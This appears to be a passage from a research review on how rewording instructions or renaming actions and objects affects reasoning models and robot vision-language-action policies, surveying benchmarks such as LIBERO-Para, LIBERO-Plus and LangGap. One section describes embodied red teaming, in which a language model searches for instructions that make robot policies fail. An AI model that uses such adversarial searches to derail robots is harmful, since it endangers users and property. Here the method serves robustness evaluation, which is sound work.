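Some renamings are much harder than others. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) tested QwQ-32B, a reasoning model trained to write out long intermediate steps before answering. It solved 96% of 300 four-block puzzles with ordinary names. The table gives its results for nine of the 20 renamings they tried.

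| Names for pick up, put down, stack, unstack | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| plant, harvest, nurture, prune | 5% |
| open, close, connect, disconnect | 5% |
| release, grasp, separate, combine | 7% |
| prosecute, acquit, testify, appeal | 14% |
| chop, serve, season, taste | 27% |
| flixate, grample, chonder, sprill | 29% |
| attack, succumb, overcome, feast | 33% |
| whisper, banish, entangle, unmask | 48% |
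| tltezi, jchntg, deesdu, xavirm | 65% |

In the third row, the words mean almost the opposite of the actions they stand for, since "release" picks a block up and "grasp" puts it down. Kharlapenko and colleagues propose that names do the most harm when they belong together in some other activity, such as gardening or a trial, because the model then has trouble ignoring their usual meanings.

The full set of names doesn't fit this idea very well. The cooking disguise is the most coherent because it also describes the blocks with words like "plated" and "simmering", yet the model solved 27% of those puzzles. The gardening disguise describes them with "crystal" and "vortex", which are unrelated to gardens. With nonsense words like "flixate", which have no misleading meaning, the model still solved only 29%. Misleading meanings probably explain the worst scores, but losing the helpful meaning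 of "pick up" seems to lower performance on its own.

The 65% for random strings is a special case because the model recognised the puzzle as Blocksworld and translated the strings back, using about 2,000 tokens of reasoning instead of the usual 15,000 to 20,000. Kharlapenko and colleagues suspect that the model's training data contained some version of that renaming.

At first, QwQ's internal vectors for different names of the same action had little in common. They became more alike over roughly the first 7,000 tokens of its reasoning, as though the model were inferring from the rules what "attack" means in this puzzle. The model that QwQ was built from showed a similar change when it processed the same text, so this ability doesn't depend on the extra training for reasoning. That training mainly makes the model produce enough text to benefit from this ability.

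To test whether the new vectors matter, the researchers averaged them across disguises and inserted the averages into an early part of the model's reasoning on other puzzles. This is close to the test that the early studies of instruction followers lacked, though the inserted vectors did not come from the original names. Accuracy rose by 1.4 points on average at the layer with the most reliable effect, and by up to 11 points for a single disguise. Better word vectors evidently help, but the average gain is too small to explain most of the loss. Even random vectors improved accuracy in the early layers, perhaps because they weakened the words' usual meanings.

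### Reasoning models and random strings

Newer models lose much less performance when names change. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) created 360 new problems in eight planning domains, some with hundreds of blocks, and then replaced every name with a random string. They compared language models with conventional planning programs, including Scorpion Maidu, a winner of the 2023 International Planning Competition.

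| Planner | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, random strings | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 | 0% |

Despite the changed names, Gemini 3.1 Pro identified four of the eight domains in its written reasoning, including Blocksworld and the box-pushing game Sokoban. Memories of similar problems may have helped, but they can't be the main explanation for how well it did, because the number of solved problems fell by seven both in the four domains it recognised (from 104 to 97) and in the four it didn't (from 141 to 134).

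Renaming still made the problems harder. Gemini 3.1 Pro used many more reasoning tokens on the renamed problems and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536. A capable model seems able to compensate for the loss of meaningful names by reasoning longer.

Not every recent model can absorb a change of name. La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, tested models on delivery problems with ordinary and with deceptive names. Gemini 3 Flash solved 96.8% of the problems with ordinary names and 97.5% of those with deceptive names, while GPT-5.4 solved 49.3% and 7.3%. GPT-5.4 also solved only a third of the Mystery Blocksworld problems, where names are disguised, but it solved even fewer (21.3%) in a warehouse task with ordinary names, so disguised names were not its only difficulty.

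GPT-5.4 reached 100% on both disguised tasks when it translated the problem into PDDL, a formal planning language, and a conventional program searched for a plan. It could therefore restate unfamiliar rules correctly, at least when a validator checked its translation, even though it often failed to plan with them. Another language model graded the answers by comparing them with reference plans, which may have introduced some errors.

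### When the meaning of a name matters

How much an agent needs the word meanings it learned in pretraining depends on what else in the text explains a name. It doesn't need them if the goal and the room description use the same string for an object. If the prompt gives full rules for a new name, a strong reasoning model can work out what the name stands for, although a misleading everyday meaning makes this harder. The agent needs pretrained meanings when nothing else connects two expressions, such as "move ahead" and "go forward", or "refrigerator" in a goal and "fridge 1" in a kitchen.

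This distinction could explain a result for recent commercial models that its discoverers found counterintuitive. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on two benchmarks. GAIA requires web browsing and work with files, and τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline. The researchers had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task. In a separate test they changed the naming conventions and data formats of the agent's tools. They scored each kind of change as

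R = min(success after the change / success before it, 1).

Most models scored close to 1 when the tools changed. Scores differed much more between models when the tasks were paraphrased, and the newest models generally improved only modestly. A renamed tool is easier in one respect, because the agent is given the new name in its list of tools and can copy it, whereas if a customer says "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription", the agent has to work out that the two mean the same thing. The tool changes may also have been milder, since they were applied at medium intensity.

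The scores probably overstate the effect of paraphrasing somewhat. These agents often succeed on one attempt and fail on the next with identical input, and the airline benchmark has only 26 tasks. Because R cannot exceed 1, lucky results after paraphrasing don't offset unlucky ones.

ALFWorld-Para rewords the goal but keeps the room's original labels. Kim and colleagues found that pretrained models with seven to eight billion parameters succeeded 43–46% less often on the reworded goals, even though these models had no reinforcement learning on the household tasks. Overfitting to training instructions therefore can't be the only reason language-model agents fail on reworded goals.

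## How much do today's robot policies lose when an instruction is reworded?

A robot policy fine-tuned only on instructions that say "stove" depends on pretrained knowledge when a user says "cooktop". The usual benchmark can't show whether that knowledge survives fine-tuning.

### How developers build a VLA

The image encoder in the pretrained vision-language model that developers start from turns each camera image into a series of vectors, and a language model processes these together with the vectors for the instruction. The policy then turns the result into movement. OpenVLA's language model produces movements as a series of tokens, much as it would produce words. π0.5 uses a separate network, called an action expert, which starts from random numbers and refines them into a short sequence of movements. Kim and colleagues, who built LIBERO-Para, list the vision-language part of π0.5 at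 three billion parameters and the action expert at 0.3 billion.

Most of these policies then learn from robot data in two stages. The first uses a large, varied collection, such as the 970,000 trajectories behind OpenVLA-OFT. In the second, developers fine-tune the policy on a small set of demonstrations from the place where the robot will work. For π0.5 on LIBERO, the second stage takes 30,000 steps of 256 samples, or about 7.7 million in total. These samples come from 40 tasks with one instruction each, so the network processes each instruction about 190,000 times on average, always in the same words.

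Other robot datasets offer little more variety. DROID has at most three instructions per recorded trajectory, and Bridge has one, according to Srikanth, Liang and colleagues (*Red-Teaming Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Prompt Generation*, 2026). Wanna, Luhtaru and colleagues audited several widely used datasets and found limited linguistic diversity (*Limited Linguistic Diversity in Embodied AI Datasets*).

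### Why LIBERO hides the problem

*LIBERO* introduced 130 table-top tasks for a simulated Franka Panda arm to study how robots transfer knowledge between tasks, not how they handle language. Researchers usually test VLAs on four suites of ten tasks (Spatial, Object, Goal and Long), with 50 human demonstrations per task (*RoMAN-Flow*, 2026). The test varies the positions of objects but repeats the training instructions exactly. Recent models average well above 90% success, and *RageVLA* (2026) calls the four suites saturated.

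In three of the suites, the opening camera image can reveal the task. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) replaced every instruction with a generic command such as "do something", and π0, the predecessor of π0.5, still succeeded in 29% to 43% of episodes on those suites. It succeeded in 2.2% on the Goal suite, where all ten tasks start from the same scene and only the instruction indicates what to do. LIBERO-Para therefore rewords the Goal tasks.

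### 4,092 ways to ask for ten things

Kim and colleagues used the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro to paraphrase the action and the object separately, check the paraphrases, combine them and check the combinations. Of the 43 types, three change only the object's description, ten change only the action's, and 30 change both. Those 30 types account for 2,963 of the 4,092 sentences. Fifteen people judged a random sample of 205 sentences, and all but one won majority approval. When the researchers required twelve of the fifteen to agree, 183 passed. Most disagreement was about indirect requests.

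The researchers tested seven configurations of five policies and ran each paraphrase five times. The last two columns of the table separate paraphrases that keep the object names, possibly with an added word as in "gas stove", from those that replace them.

| Policy (parameters) | Training wording | All paraphrases | Loss (points) | Names kept | Names replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 (4.7 billion) | 98.8% | 76.0% | 22.8 | 89.4% | 63.8% |
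| π0.5 (3.3 billion) | 97.6% | 71.4% | 26.2 | 88.5% | 56.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, all four suites (7.5 billion) | 96.1% | 63.7% | 32.4 | 90.4% | 39.4% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, Goal suite only (7.5 billion) | 97.9% | 64.7% | 33.2 | 90.0% | 41.7% |
| X-VLA (0.9 billion) | 97.8% | 62.1% | 35.7 | 80.2% | 46.1% |
| π0.5, only the action expert fine-tuned | 78.6% | 39.1% | 39.5 | 50.0% | 30.2% |
| VLA-Adapter (0.6 billion) | 98.2% | 46.3% | 51.9 | 66.2% | 29.1% |

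A policy's success rate on the original instructions is a poor predictor of how much it loses when they are reworded. VLA-Adapter had the second-highest score on the original instructions and lost the most. Training on more tasks did not help OpenVLA-OFT, which lost about as much after training on all four suites as after training on one. Size alone is also a poor predictor. The largest model did only slightly better than X-VLA, which has about an eighth as many parameters.

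### Why object names matter most

Kim and colleagues identify new object names as the main cause of failure. Averaged over the policies, adding "carefully" to an instruction left success at about 91%, while replacing only the object's name reduced it to about 71%. Among the policies in the table, OpenVLA-OFT fits this explanation best. The version trained on the Goal suite lost only 8 points on paraphrases that kept the object names, even though nearly all of these paraphrases changed the verb, sentence structure or directness of the request. It lost another 48 points when the names changed too.

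The explanation is incomplete for VLA-Adapter. Its success fell by 32 points even when the names stayed the same, so other changes in wording must also lower its success. Indirect requests are hard for most of the policies. Averaged over all object wordings, success was about 48% for questions ("Is the stove heating up?") and hints ("The stove is still off"), compared with 83% when the action's wording did not change.

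Kim and colleagues attribute the difference partly to how few actions a table-top robot can take. A stove on this table can only be turned on, so the policy can often choose the right movement without recognising the verb. They also point out that each object has only one name across the ten instructions, so the fine-tuning data never includes two names for the same object.

The wording of the instructions may be another reason. Six of the ten begin with "put", and three of those are "put the bowl on the plate", "put the bowl on the stove" and "put the bowl on top of the cabinet". These three share both the verb and "bowl", so a policy that fits the demonstrations must respond strongly to the final noun. The one-string argument implies that training puts no comparable pressure on the policy to treat "cooktop" like "stove".

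Some of the loss may come from unnatural synonyms. One paraphrase of "put the cream cheese in the bowl" is "put the cheese spread in the vessel", which few people would say in a kitchen. The human check makes it unlikely that many paraphrases describe the wrong task, but it doesn't show how often users choose such wordings.

### Wrong paths or clumsy movements?

A robot can fail by heading for the wrong object or by dropping the right one. To distinguish these cases, Kim and colleagues averaged the paths of the robot's hand in successful episodes of each task to get a reference path. They compared failed episodes with this reference using dynamic time warping, which aligns two paths as closely as possible, even if one is slower, and measures the remaining distance. They classed a failed episode as taking a different path if it was further from the reference than any successful episode of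 that task.

By this measure, between 79.5% and 95.5% of each policy's failures followed a different path. For π0.5, for example, 26.2% of all episodes failed on a different path and 2.4% failed close to the reference. Stricter thresholds raised the share of failures that followed a different path, so the result doesn't depend on the researchers' choice of threshold.

They call these failures "planning-level", meaning that the policy misidentified the task. This is plausible, but distance alone doesn't prove it. Failed episodes often continue until the time limit, and a robot that dropped the right bottle and then kept moving would also end up far from the reference. The comparison doesn't include whether the gripper was open or closed, or whether the path matches one of the other nine tasks. Checking for such matches would show directly how often a robot told to "put the bowl on the cooktop"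 takes it to the plate instead.

### Giving more credit for harder paraphrases

A success rate gives "carefully turn on the stove" the same weight as "Is the range hot yet?". Kim and colleagues therefore propose a score called PRIDE, which gives more credit for succeeding with wordings further from the original. It combines two similarities. The first compares the content words o₁, …, oₙ of the original with the content words pⱼ of the paraphrase, using a pretrained encoder e:

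S_K = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(e(oᵢ), e(pⱼ))

Each original word is matched with its closest counterpart in the paraphrase, and S_K is the average similarity. The second compares grammar. Software parses both sentences into trees, T_O and T_P, labelled with parts of speech and grammatical relations instead of words. The tree edit distance, TED, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one tree into the other:

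S_T = 1 − TED(T_O, T_P) / (|T_O| + |T_P|)

Here |T| is the number of nodes in a tree. The paraphrase distance is then

PD = 1 − [αS_K + (1 − α)S_T], with α = 0.5 by default.

A successful episode earns PD and a failed one earns nothing.

For example, "turn on the stove" can be paraphrased as "turn on the range". If the content words are "turn" and "stove", then "turn" matches itself with a similarity of 1. A similarity of 0.32 between "stove" and "range" would give the published S_K of (1 + 0.32)/2 = 0.66. The published S_T is 0.62, so PD = 1 − (0.66 + 0.62)/2 = 0.36. The same calculation gives the following distances for three paraphrases.

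| Paraphrase of "turn on the stove" | 1 − S_K | 1 − S_T | PD |
|---|---|---|---|
| carefully turn on the stove | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| turn on the range | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Is the range hot yet? | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.65 |

A policy that succeeds with the first two and fails with the third has a success rate of 67%, but it scores 0.42 of a possible 1.07, or 39%. The published PRIDE scores are presumably also percentages of the possible total, since they reach 69 out of 100 while the average distance for any type of paraphrase is at most 0.42.

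The structural distance of 0.38 in the middle row shows a weakness in the measure, since replacing one noun with another shouldn't change the grammar. The parser probably analysed "range" differently from "stove", perhaps as a verb. Despite such noise, paraphrase types with larger distances tended to have lower success rates, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.88 for the seven configurations. PRIDE lowered VLA-Adapter's score from 46.3 to 36.1 and π0.5's only from 71.4 to 65.4, but it ranked the seven configurations in the same order as the plain success rate.

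### Newer policies

In *IndustrialVLA-Bench*, Wang, Rao and colleagues (2026) ran LIBERO-Para on six released systems, three times each. Two of the systems, FastWAM and Cosmos Policy, are world-action models, which also learn from video how a scene changes over time. The losses below are measured from each system's own score on the Goal suite.

| System | Goal suite | LIBERO-Para | Loss (points) | Match with the official test procedure |
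|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnifoLM-VLA-0 | 97.7% | 82.2% | 15.5 | close |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 97.9% | 75.7% | 22.2 | not yet verified |
| GR00T N1.7 | 99.3% | 74.3% | 25.0 | yes |
| π0.5 | 97.9% | 71.3% | 26.6 | yes |
| Cosmos Policy | 97.9% | 70.5% | 27.4 | not yet verified |
| FastWAM | 96.5% | 51.2% | 45.3 | yes |

The two policies that both teams tested scored almost the same in both sets of tests, which is good evidence that the losses are reproducible. Not all newer policies handle rewording better. Averaged over all four LIBERO suites, the six systems score within 1.6 points of each other on the original instructions but differ by up to 31 points on the paraphrases. The three systems whose runs fully match the official procedure still differ by up to 23 points on the paraphrases.

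The amount lost also depends on who writes the paraphrases. Wang and colleagues tested the same systems on LIBERO-Plus, a benchmark that includes another set of reworded instructions. Average success on those instructions was 84%, compared with 71% on LIBERO-Para. The ranking also changed, with Cosmos Policy second on one benchmark and fifth on the other. These systems have weaknesses besides wording. On LIBERO-Plus, moving the camera reduced average success to 58%, and changes to the robot reduced it to 60%.

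### Changing one word at a time

LIBERO-Para averages over many kinds of rewording, while Watts and Cui looked for the smallest edits that make a large difference. They studied π0.5 on LIBERO and a version of π0 trained on Bridge, which its developers had fine-tuned on rephrased instructions to make it more robust. Watts and Cui generated many phrasings of each task and had a language model propose sets of phrases that differed by one edit. They ran every phrase 50 times with π0.5 and usually 72 times with π0.

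They kept a set if its best and worst phrases differed significantly. With success rates p₁ and p₂, an average rate p̄ and n trials per phrase, the test computes

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(2p̄(1 − p̄)/n)

and counts the difference as significant if z exceeds 1.96. If one phrase succeeds in 30 of 50 trials and the other in 20, then z = 0.2/0.1 = 2.0, which is just enough. For π0.5 they also required a gap of at least 18 points.

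Some effects occurred in both policies. Replacing "plate" with "dish" lowered success by 19 points for π0 and 56 for π0.5. Other effects depended on the task. Adding "purple" to "eggplant" raised success by 61 points on one task and lowered it by 30 on another. General words such as "can", "dish" and "thing" tended to do worse than everyday specific names, even when those names were missing from the training data. Lower-case "pepsi" beat "soda" by 39 points and capitalized "Pepsi" by 44. A language model can split the two spellings into different tokens with different embeddings, so Watts and Cui suggest that the policy is sensitive to tokens and not just to words.

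They did not correct for the number of comparisons. With 426 candidate pairs for π0.5 and a 5% threshold, they expect about 21 significant results by chance. The largest effects can't be flukes of this kind, because they would pass even a strict correction. That correction would divide the 5% by 426 and require a z of about 3.85, which any gap of 39 points or more reaches with 50 trials per phrase. The "dish" result for π0.5 passes easily, but a gap of 20 points may not. For π0, the 72 trials covered only 24 arrangements of the objects, repeated three times, so they carry less information than 72 independent trials would. The published list for π0 keeps only the largest difference for each task and kind of edit, which makes the typical effect look bigger than it is.

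For π0.5, 44% of candidate pairs differed significantly by at least 18 points on tasks from the fine-tuning data. On other tasks only 5% did, about what chance would produce. Watts and Cui take this as a sign that fine-tuned performance depends on memorised phrasings, but the low figure could also come from a policy whose behaviour depends little on the instruction in unfamiliar tasks.

### How much better wording can recover

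If phrasing matters this much, some apparent failures on new tasks may be caused by the instruction's wording. Watts and Cui tested this with π0 on twelve Bridge tasks, seven of which had instructions containing at least one noun absent from the training text. With the standard instructions, π0's success rate was 21 percentage points lower on those seven tasks than on the other five.

For each task, a vision-language model wrote 16 phrasings, the researchers scored them in simulation, and the model used the scores to write the next 16. After three rounds, the researchers retested the best phrase for each task. The gap between familiar and unfamiliar tasks shrank to 3 points. The improvement was the same on six object arrangements not used to choose the phrases. This check matters because the highest of 48 noisy scores usually overstates how well a phrase works.

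Much of the apparent inability to handle new tasks was therefore a problem of phrasing, at least on these twelve tasks, which are a small sample for estimating a gap between two groups. The search also needs a simulator that can report success, so the result shows what the policy can do with ideal wording rather than what a user would get.

Users' own wording gave much poorer results. The researchers collected 392 phrases from acquaintances aged 11 to 85, who watched a video of each task and wrote how they would ask a child, an adult and a robot to do it. π0 succeeded with these phrases 23.0% of the time, compared with 36.1% for the standard instructions. Deliberately convoluted phrases did about as badly as the users' (24.5%). The standard figure rests on a single phrase per task, so the size of the difference is uncertain. (Watts and Cui also turned their findings into rules for rephrasing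 requests automatically.)

### Average and worst-case wordings

A policy can handle most paraphrases and still fail completely on a few. If E(g) is the set of texts equivalent to instruction g, the policy's average robustness is the mean of S(π, g′) over E(g), and its worst-case robustness is the minimum.

Embodied red teaming searches for that minimum. Karnik, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models*, gave GPT-4o a task and a picture of the scene, and asked it for instructions that would challenge the robot. Instructions that made the robot fail could then serve as examples for the next round. OpenVLA's success at picking up a Coke can fell from 76% to 31% in the first round. Tong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Linguistic Fragility in Vision-Language-Action Models via Diversity-Aware Red Teaming*, trained a model to find such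 instructions, which reduced average success from 93% to 6% for π0 and OpenVLA. These searches can also find sentences that change the task. For example, Karnik and colleagues list "Use your gripper to gently grasp the can" among the failures, but it doesn't ask the robot to lift the can.

Ordinary rephrasings do much less damage to the stronger policies than instructions from embodied red teaming. Srikanth and colleagues compared the two on the Goal suite. When GPT-4o rephrased the instructions, success fell from 97% to 90% for OpenVLA-OFT and from 97% to 91% for π0.5. Red teaming reduced it to 66% and 62%, respectively. GR00T N1.6, which started at 77%, fell to 28% with ordinary rephrasings and to 18% with red teaming.

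LIBERO-Para, where π0.5 scores 71%, falls between these two kinds of test. Its developers did not search for wordings that cause failures, but they weighted all types of paraphrase roughly equally, so about half the sentences rename an object and more than a quarter are questions, hints or requests for permission. The loss would be smaller for a user who mostly says "stove" and could be much larger for one who says "hot plate".

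Nearly all these measurements come from simulation. Srikanth and colleagues also tested a real arm, which pushed a Coke can in 9 of 10 attempts with the original instruction. With four rewordings that their search found, it succeeded in 0, 8, 5 and 10 of 10 attempts, compared with 4, 7, 4 and 10 for the simulated arm on the same instructions.

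## Does a steady score show understanding or a policy that ignores its instruction?

A policy that ignores its instruction succeeds equally often after a rewording. Suppose every demonstration with a certain table layout puts the bowl on the plate. A policy that does this whenever the camera shows that layout will score the same for "put the bowl on the plate", "set the dish down on the platter" and an empty string. Researchers therefore need other tests to distinguish it from a policy that understands both sentences.

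### Blank and nonsensical instructions

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten models on LIBERO tasks varied in seven ways, including camera position, lighting and wording. To vary the wording, they used a language model to add irrelevant detail to the instructions, replace object names with descriptions, or make the request less direct. In one example, the plate in "push the plate to the front of the stove" became "the flat surface used for holding food". Rewriting the instructions lowered success by 25.3 points on average, a smaller drop than from any other change except new background textures.

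Fei and colleagues suspected that the models were barely using the instructions. When they gave OpenVLA-OFT an empty instruction, its success rate on the Object suite hardly changed. They then changed the target in both the instruction and the success test, for example from alphabet soup to tomato sauce. The success rate fell almost to zero, and in the episodes they describe, the robot still picked up the original item. They concluded that the policy behaves as if it maps images directly to actions.

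A loss of 25 points is too large to call insensitivity, since π0.5 loses about as much on LIBERO-Para. The average also hides large differences between suites. With rewritten instructions, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 99.0% of episodes on Object, 87.0% on Long, 80.5% on Spatial and 53.2% on Goal. The original OpenVLA scored between 21% and 28% on every suite, down from an average of 76.5% with the training instructions. Neither pattern fits a policy that ignores language everywhere. The 2025 abstract says models tend to ignore instructions completely, but the abstract of the conference version, Fei, Wang and colleagues' *LIBERO-Plus* (2026), omits this claim.

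In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) replaced an instruction about salad dressing with strings such as "xxx" and "fdsgfdsgsd". The robot still made nearly the same movements and reached for the salad dressing.

Later papers summarise *LIBERO-PRO* in opposite ways. Li and colleagues cite it as evidence that models collapse under minimal rewording, while Hou and Zhao (2026), in *LangGap*, cite it as evidence that models make the same movements when the text is meaningless. The paper partly supports both summaries. Its introduction reports "severe sensitivity" to paraphrases, but its results section calls the models' stability under changed instructions illusory and attributes it to overfitting. The near-total failures in its main results came from moving the objects or changing the task. Robustness to paraphrases was limited and varied between models and suites. The demonstration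 with nonsense strings used a task from the Object suite, so it doesn't show what happens in scenes where several trained tasks are possible.

Failures on blank or nonsensical strings are also hard to interpret. A policy never sees such strings in training, so it may fail because the input is strange rather than because information is missing. *LangForce* (2026) avoids this problem by training a policy without any instructions. That policy succeeded in 44.6% of episodes across 24 tasks from the RoboCasa benchmark, compared with 47.8% for a similar policy trained with instructions. The scenes therefore contain most of the information these policies need. The comparison doesn't show whether the policy trained with instructions uses them, because it could succeed about as often either way.

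### A different task on the same table

If k different tasks start from an identical scene, and one attempt can complete only one of them, a policy that ignores its instruction can have an average success rate of at most 1/k. Hou and Zhao built their benchmark on this principle by writing 59 new tasks for existing LIBERO scenes without moving the objects. They checked that each task was physically possible. π0.5 completed 93.8% of episodes on the 40 original tasks and 21.4% on the new ones.

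| What the new instruction changes | New tasks | π0.5's success |
|---|---|---|
| The object to pick up | 38 | 29.3% |
| The place to put it | 13 | 0% |
| The description that distinguishes two similar objects | 5 | 11.0% |
| The action, to opening a drawer | 3 | 31.7% |

Hou and Zhao conclude that current policies largely ignore language. But a robot that tried the new task could also fail because it had never learned the movement. After training on 56 demonstrations of one new task, π0.5's success on it rose from 3.75% to 90%. This confirms that the task was feasible, but the demonstrations taught the movement and the instruction together, so the improvement doesn't show which one the policy had lacked. The comparison with other policies is weaker because π0 completed only 48.3% of episodes on the original tasks in Hou and Zhao's tests, compared with 94.2% in *LIBERO-Plus*. Its 8.6% on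 the new tasks may therefore partly reflect how Hou and Zhao ran it.

A control experiment by Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues (2026), in *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties*, avoids the problem of unlearned movements. They used the Goal suite, whose ten tasks share one scene, and replaced the original task's instruction with that of another task in the suite. Every model they tested completed the requested task in 75.8% to 98.8% of episodes, and none ever completed the original.

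These policies can therefore use an instruction to choose among tasks they have learned in the same scene. Hou and Zhao's results suggest that π0.5 rarely extends this ability to new combinations of objects and places. The one-string argument predicts this behaviour if an instruction works mainly as a task identifier.

### Measuring instruction reliance

Li and colleagues measured how much of a policy's success depends on its instruction. Their wrong-instruction probe gives the policy the training instruction of another task in the same suite, but keeps the scene, the starting position and the success test of the original task. For instance, the robot might receive "turn on the stove" while the simulator checks whether the bowl is on the plate. If the robot puts the bowl on the plate anyway, it didn't need the correct instruction. With g as the correct instruction and h as the wrong one,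 instruction reliance is

[S(π, g) − S(π, h)] / S(π, g),

with both success rates measured on the original task. On the Spatial suite, π0.5 scored 98.8% with the correct instruction and 72.4% with the wrong one, so its reliance was 26.4/98.8, or 27%. Unlike a blank string, the wrong instruction is a fluent sentence that the policy met in training.

They separately measured the effect of giving the policy one paraphrase for a whole episode.

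| Suite | Policy | Correct instruction | Wrong instruction | Reliance | Effect of a paraphrase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | OpenVLA | 85.6% | 2.4% | 97% | −38.0 |
| Spatial | OpenVLA-OFT | 96.8% | 74.4% | 23% | −1.0 |
| Spatial | π0.5 | 98.8% | 72.4% | 27% | −1.2 |
| Object | OpenVLA | 87.6% | 1.2% | 99% | −15.6 |
| Object | OpenVLA-OFT | 98.0% | 96.4% | 2% | −1.6 |
| Object | π0.5 | 98.0% | 32.0% | 67% | +1.0 |
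| Goal | OpenVLA | 76.0% | 0.0% | 100% | −36.8 |
| Goal | OpenVLA-OFT | 100.0% | 0.0% | 100% | −10.4 |
| Goal | π0.5 | 97.2% | 0.0% | 100% | −7.2 |
| Long | OpenVLA | 55.0% | 0.0% | 100% | −19.0 |
| Long | OpenVLA-OFT | 95.0% | 87.0% | 8% | −3.0 |
| Long | π0.5 | 95.0% | 58.0% | 39% | −4.0 |

Rewording clearly lowered success only where a policy depended heavily on its instruction. OpenVLA depended on its instruction and lost success in every suite. OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 had a statistically clear loss only on Goal, where their reliance was 100%. On Object, OpenVLA-OFT still picked up the right item in 96% of episodes when the instruction named something else. The same policy can therefore nearly ignore language in one suite and rely on it in another. OpenVLA-OFT has a separately trained version for each suite, which could contribute to the difference, but π0.5 used the same weights throughout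 and its reliance still ranged from 27% to 100%.

This relation is partly arithmetic, because a paraphrase that does no more harm than another task's instruction can lower success by at most S(π, g) − S(π, h). For OpenVLA-OFT on Object, that limit is 1.6 points, so its steady score there is almost no evidence of whether it understands synonyms. A high average can be weak evidence for the same reason. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 91.2% success on the rewritten instructions of LIBERO-Plus, the best result in its comparison, but that average includes the Object suite.

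It is more informative to divide the paraphrase loss by the largest loss the probe allows:

[S(π, g) − S(π, g′)] / [S(π, g) − S(π, h)]

On Goal, this fraction was 10% for OpenVLA-OFT, 7% for π0.5 and 48% for OpenVLA. The two newer policies used their instructions there and still followed most rewordings. π0.5 on Object is an even stronger example. It could have lost 66 points and lost none, though this result comes from only 100 episodes and the paraphrases kept the objects' names. A policy that relies heavily on its instruction can therefore lose points when the instruction is reworded, but it doesn't always.

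The losses on Long are too uncertain to support a strict "only". Each was measured over 100 episodes, and the 95% intervals include losses of up to 8 points for OpenVLA-OFT and 9 for π0.5. Even OpenVLA's 19-point loss isn't significant after correction for the twelve comparisons.

The probe also works less well on Long because the robot can't carry out any of the wrong instructions with the objects in the scene. Four of the ten wrong instructions on Object have the same fault, but excluding them left OpenVLA-OFT's success at 96.0%. Where the robot can carry out the wrong instruction, it may do so even if it could have completed the original task without help from language, so reliance is an upper limit on how much of the success needs language. The probe also doesn't record what the robot did instead of the original task, so when OpenVLA's success fell to 2.4% on Spatial, it may have been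 following the wrong instruction or doing nothing useful. Recording success on both tasks, as Ide and colleagues did, would show which.

### Why studies of the same policy disagree

On the Goal suite, OpenVLA-OFT lost 10.4 points in the tests by Li and colleagues, about 33 on LIBERO-Para and about 45 on LIBERO-Plus. Changes to object names explain much of the difference. Li and colleagues told their language model to preserve every object, and the 10.4-point loss is close to the 8 points that the policy lost on the LIBERO-Para instructions that kept the names. LIBERO-Plus often replaces names with long descriptions. Its developers also removed variants that most of their models could solve, which makes the remaining set harder.

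Other changes can matter more for a different policy. Li and colleagues tested several kinds of rewording separately for the original OpenVLA on Spatial. Replacing words but keeping the sentence structure lowered the score by 14.8 points, typing errors and unusual capitals lowered it by 28.8, and a new sentence structure lowered it by 48.0. One restructured sentence begins "between the plate and the ramekin there is a black bowl". It has the right objects and relation, but the description of the scene comes before the request.

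How a team runs a policy also affects its score. Most of these policies predict a series of movements from one set of camera images and carry out some of them before processing new images. Ide and colleagues found that π0.5 succeeded in 85.7% of ordinary LIBERO-Object episodes when it carried out 50 movements at a time, and in 98.2% when it carried out ten. Two studies can therefore have different baseline scores before either rewords an instruction.

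### Faults in the test sentences

A test can also penalise a robot for correctly following the reworded instruction. In the study by Li and colleagues, one author judged that 78 of 240 paraphrases (32%) changed the task. On Goal, OpenVLA-OFT lost 17.3 points on those paraphrases and 8.6 on the ones judged equivalent. The original OpenVLA lost 55.8 and 31.8 points respectively. Some of the extra failures may have been correct responses to a different request, but faulty paraphrases don't explain the overall losses.

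LIBERO-Plus has a fault that is easier to verify. Ide and colleagues report that it appends simulator settings to the instructions in 8,493 of its 10,030 variants (84.7%). For example, a request to put alphabet soup in the basket ends with "view 0 0 100 0 initstate 381". Users had already reported the problem, and Ide and colleagues measured its effect by removing the settings and rerunning ten models.

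The correction raised the success of SmolVLA, a small open policy, by 17.7 to 40.8 points, depending on the suite. A version of SmolVLA fine-tuned on LIBERO-Plus data gained 28.4 to 51.7 points. The other eight models changed by at most 8.2 points. On the Object variants, π0 led the fine-tuned SmolVLA by 36.5 points before the correction and trailed it by 12.4 points afterward.

The number of unaffected variants, 1,537, matches the benchmark's count of reworded instructions, so the language scores seem to be free of this fault. The tests of camera position, lighting and other visual changes have it because they also changed the text. If the 2025 experiments used the same strings, they ranked language as the second least harmful change by comparing rewording with mixtures of visual and textual changes. The correction had only a modest effect on π0 and OpenVLA-OFT, but Ide and colleagues did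 not test the other eight models from the original study.

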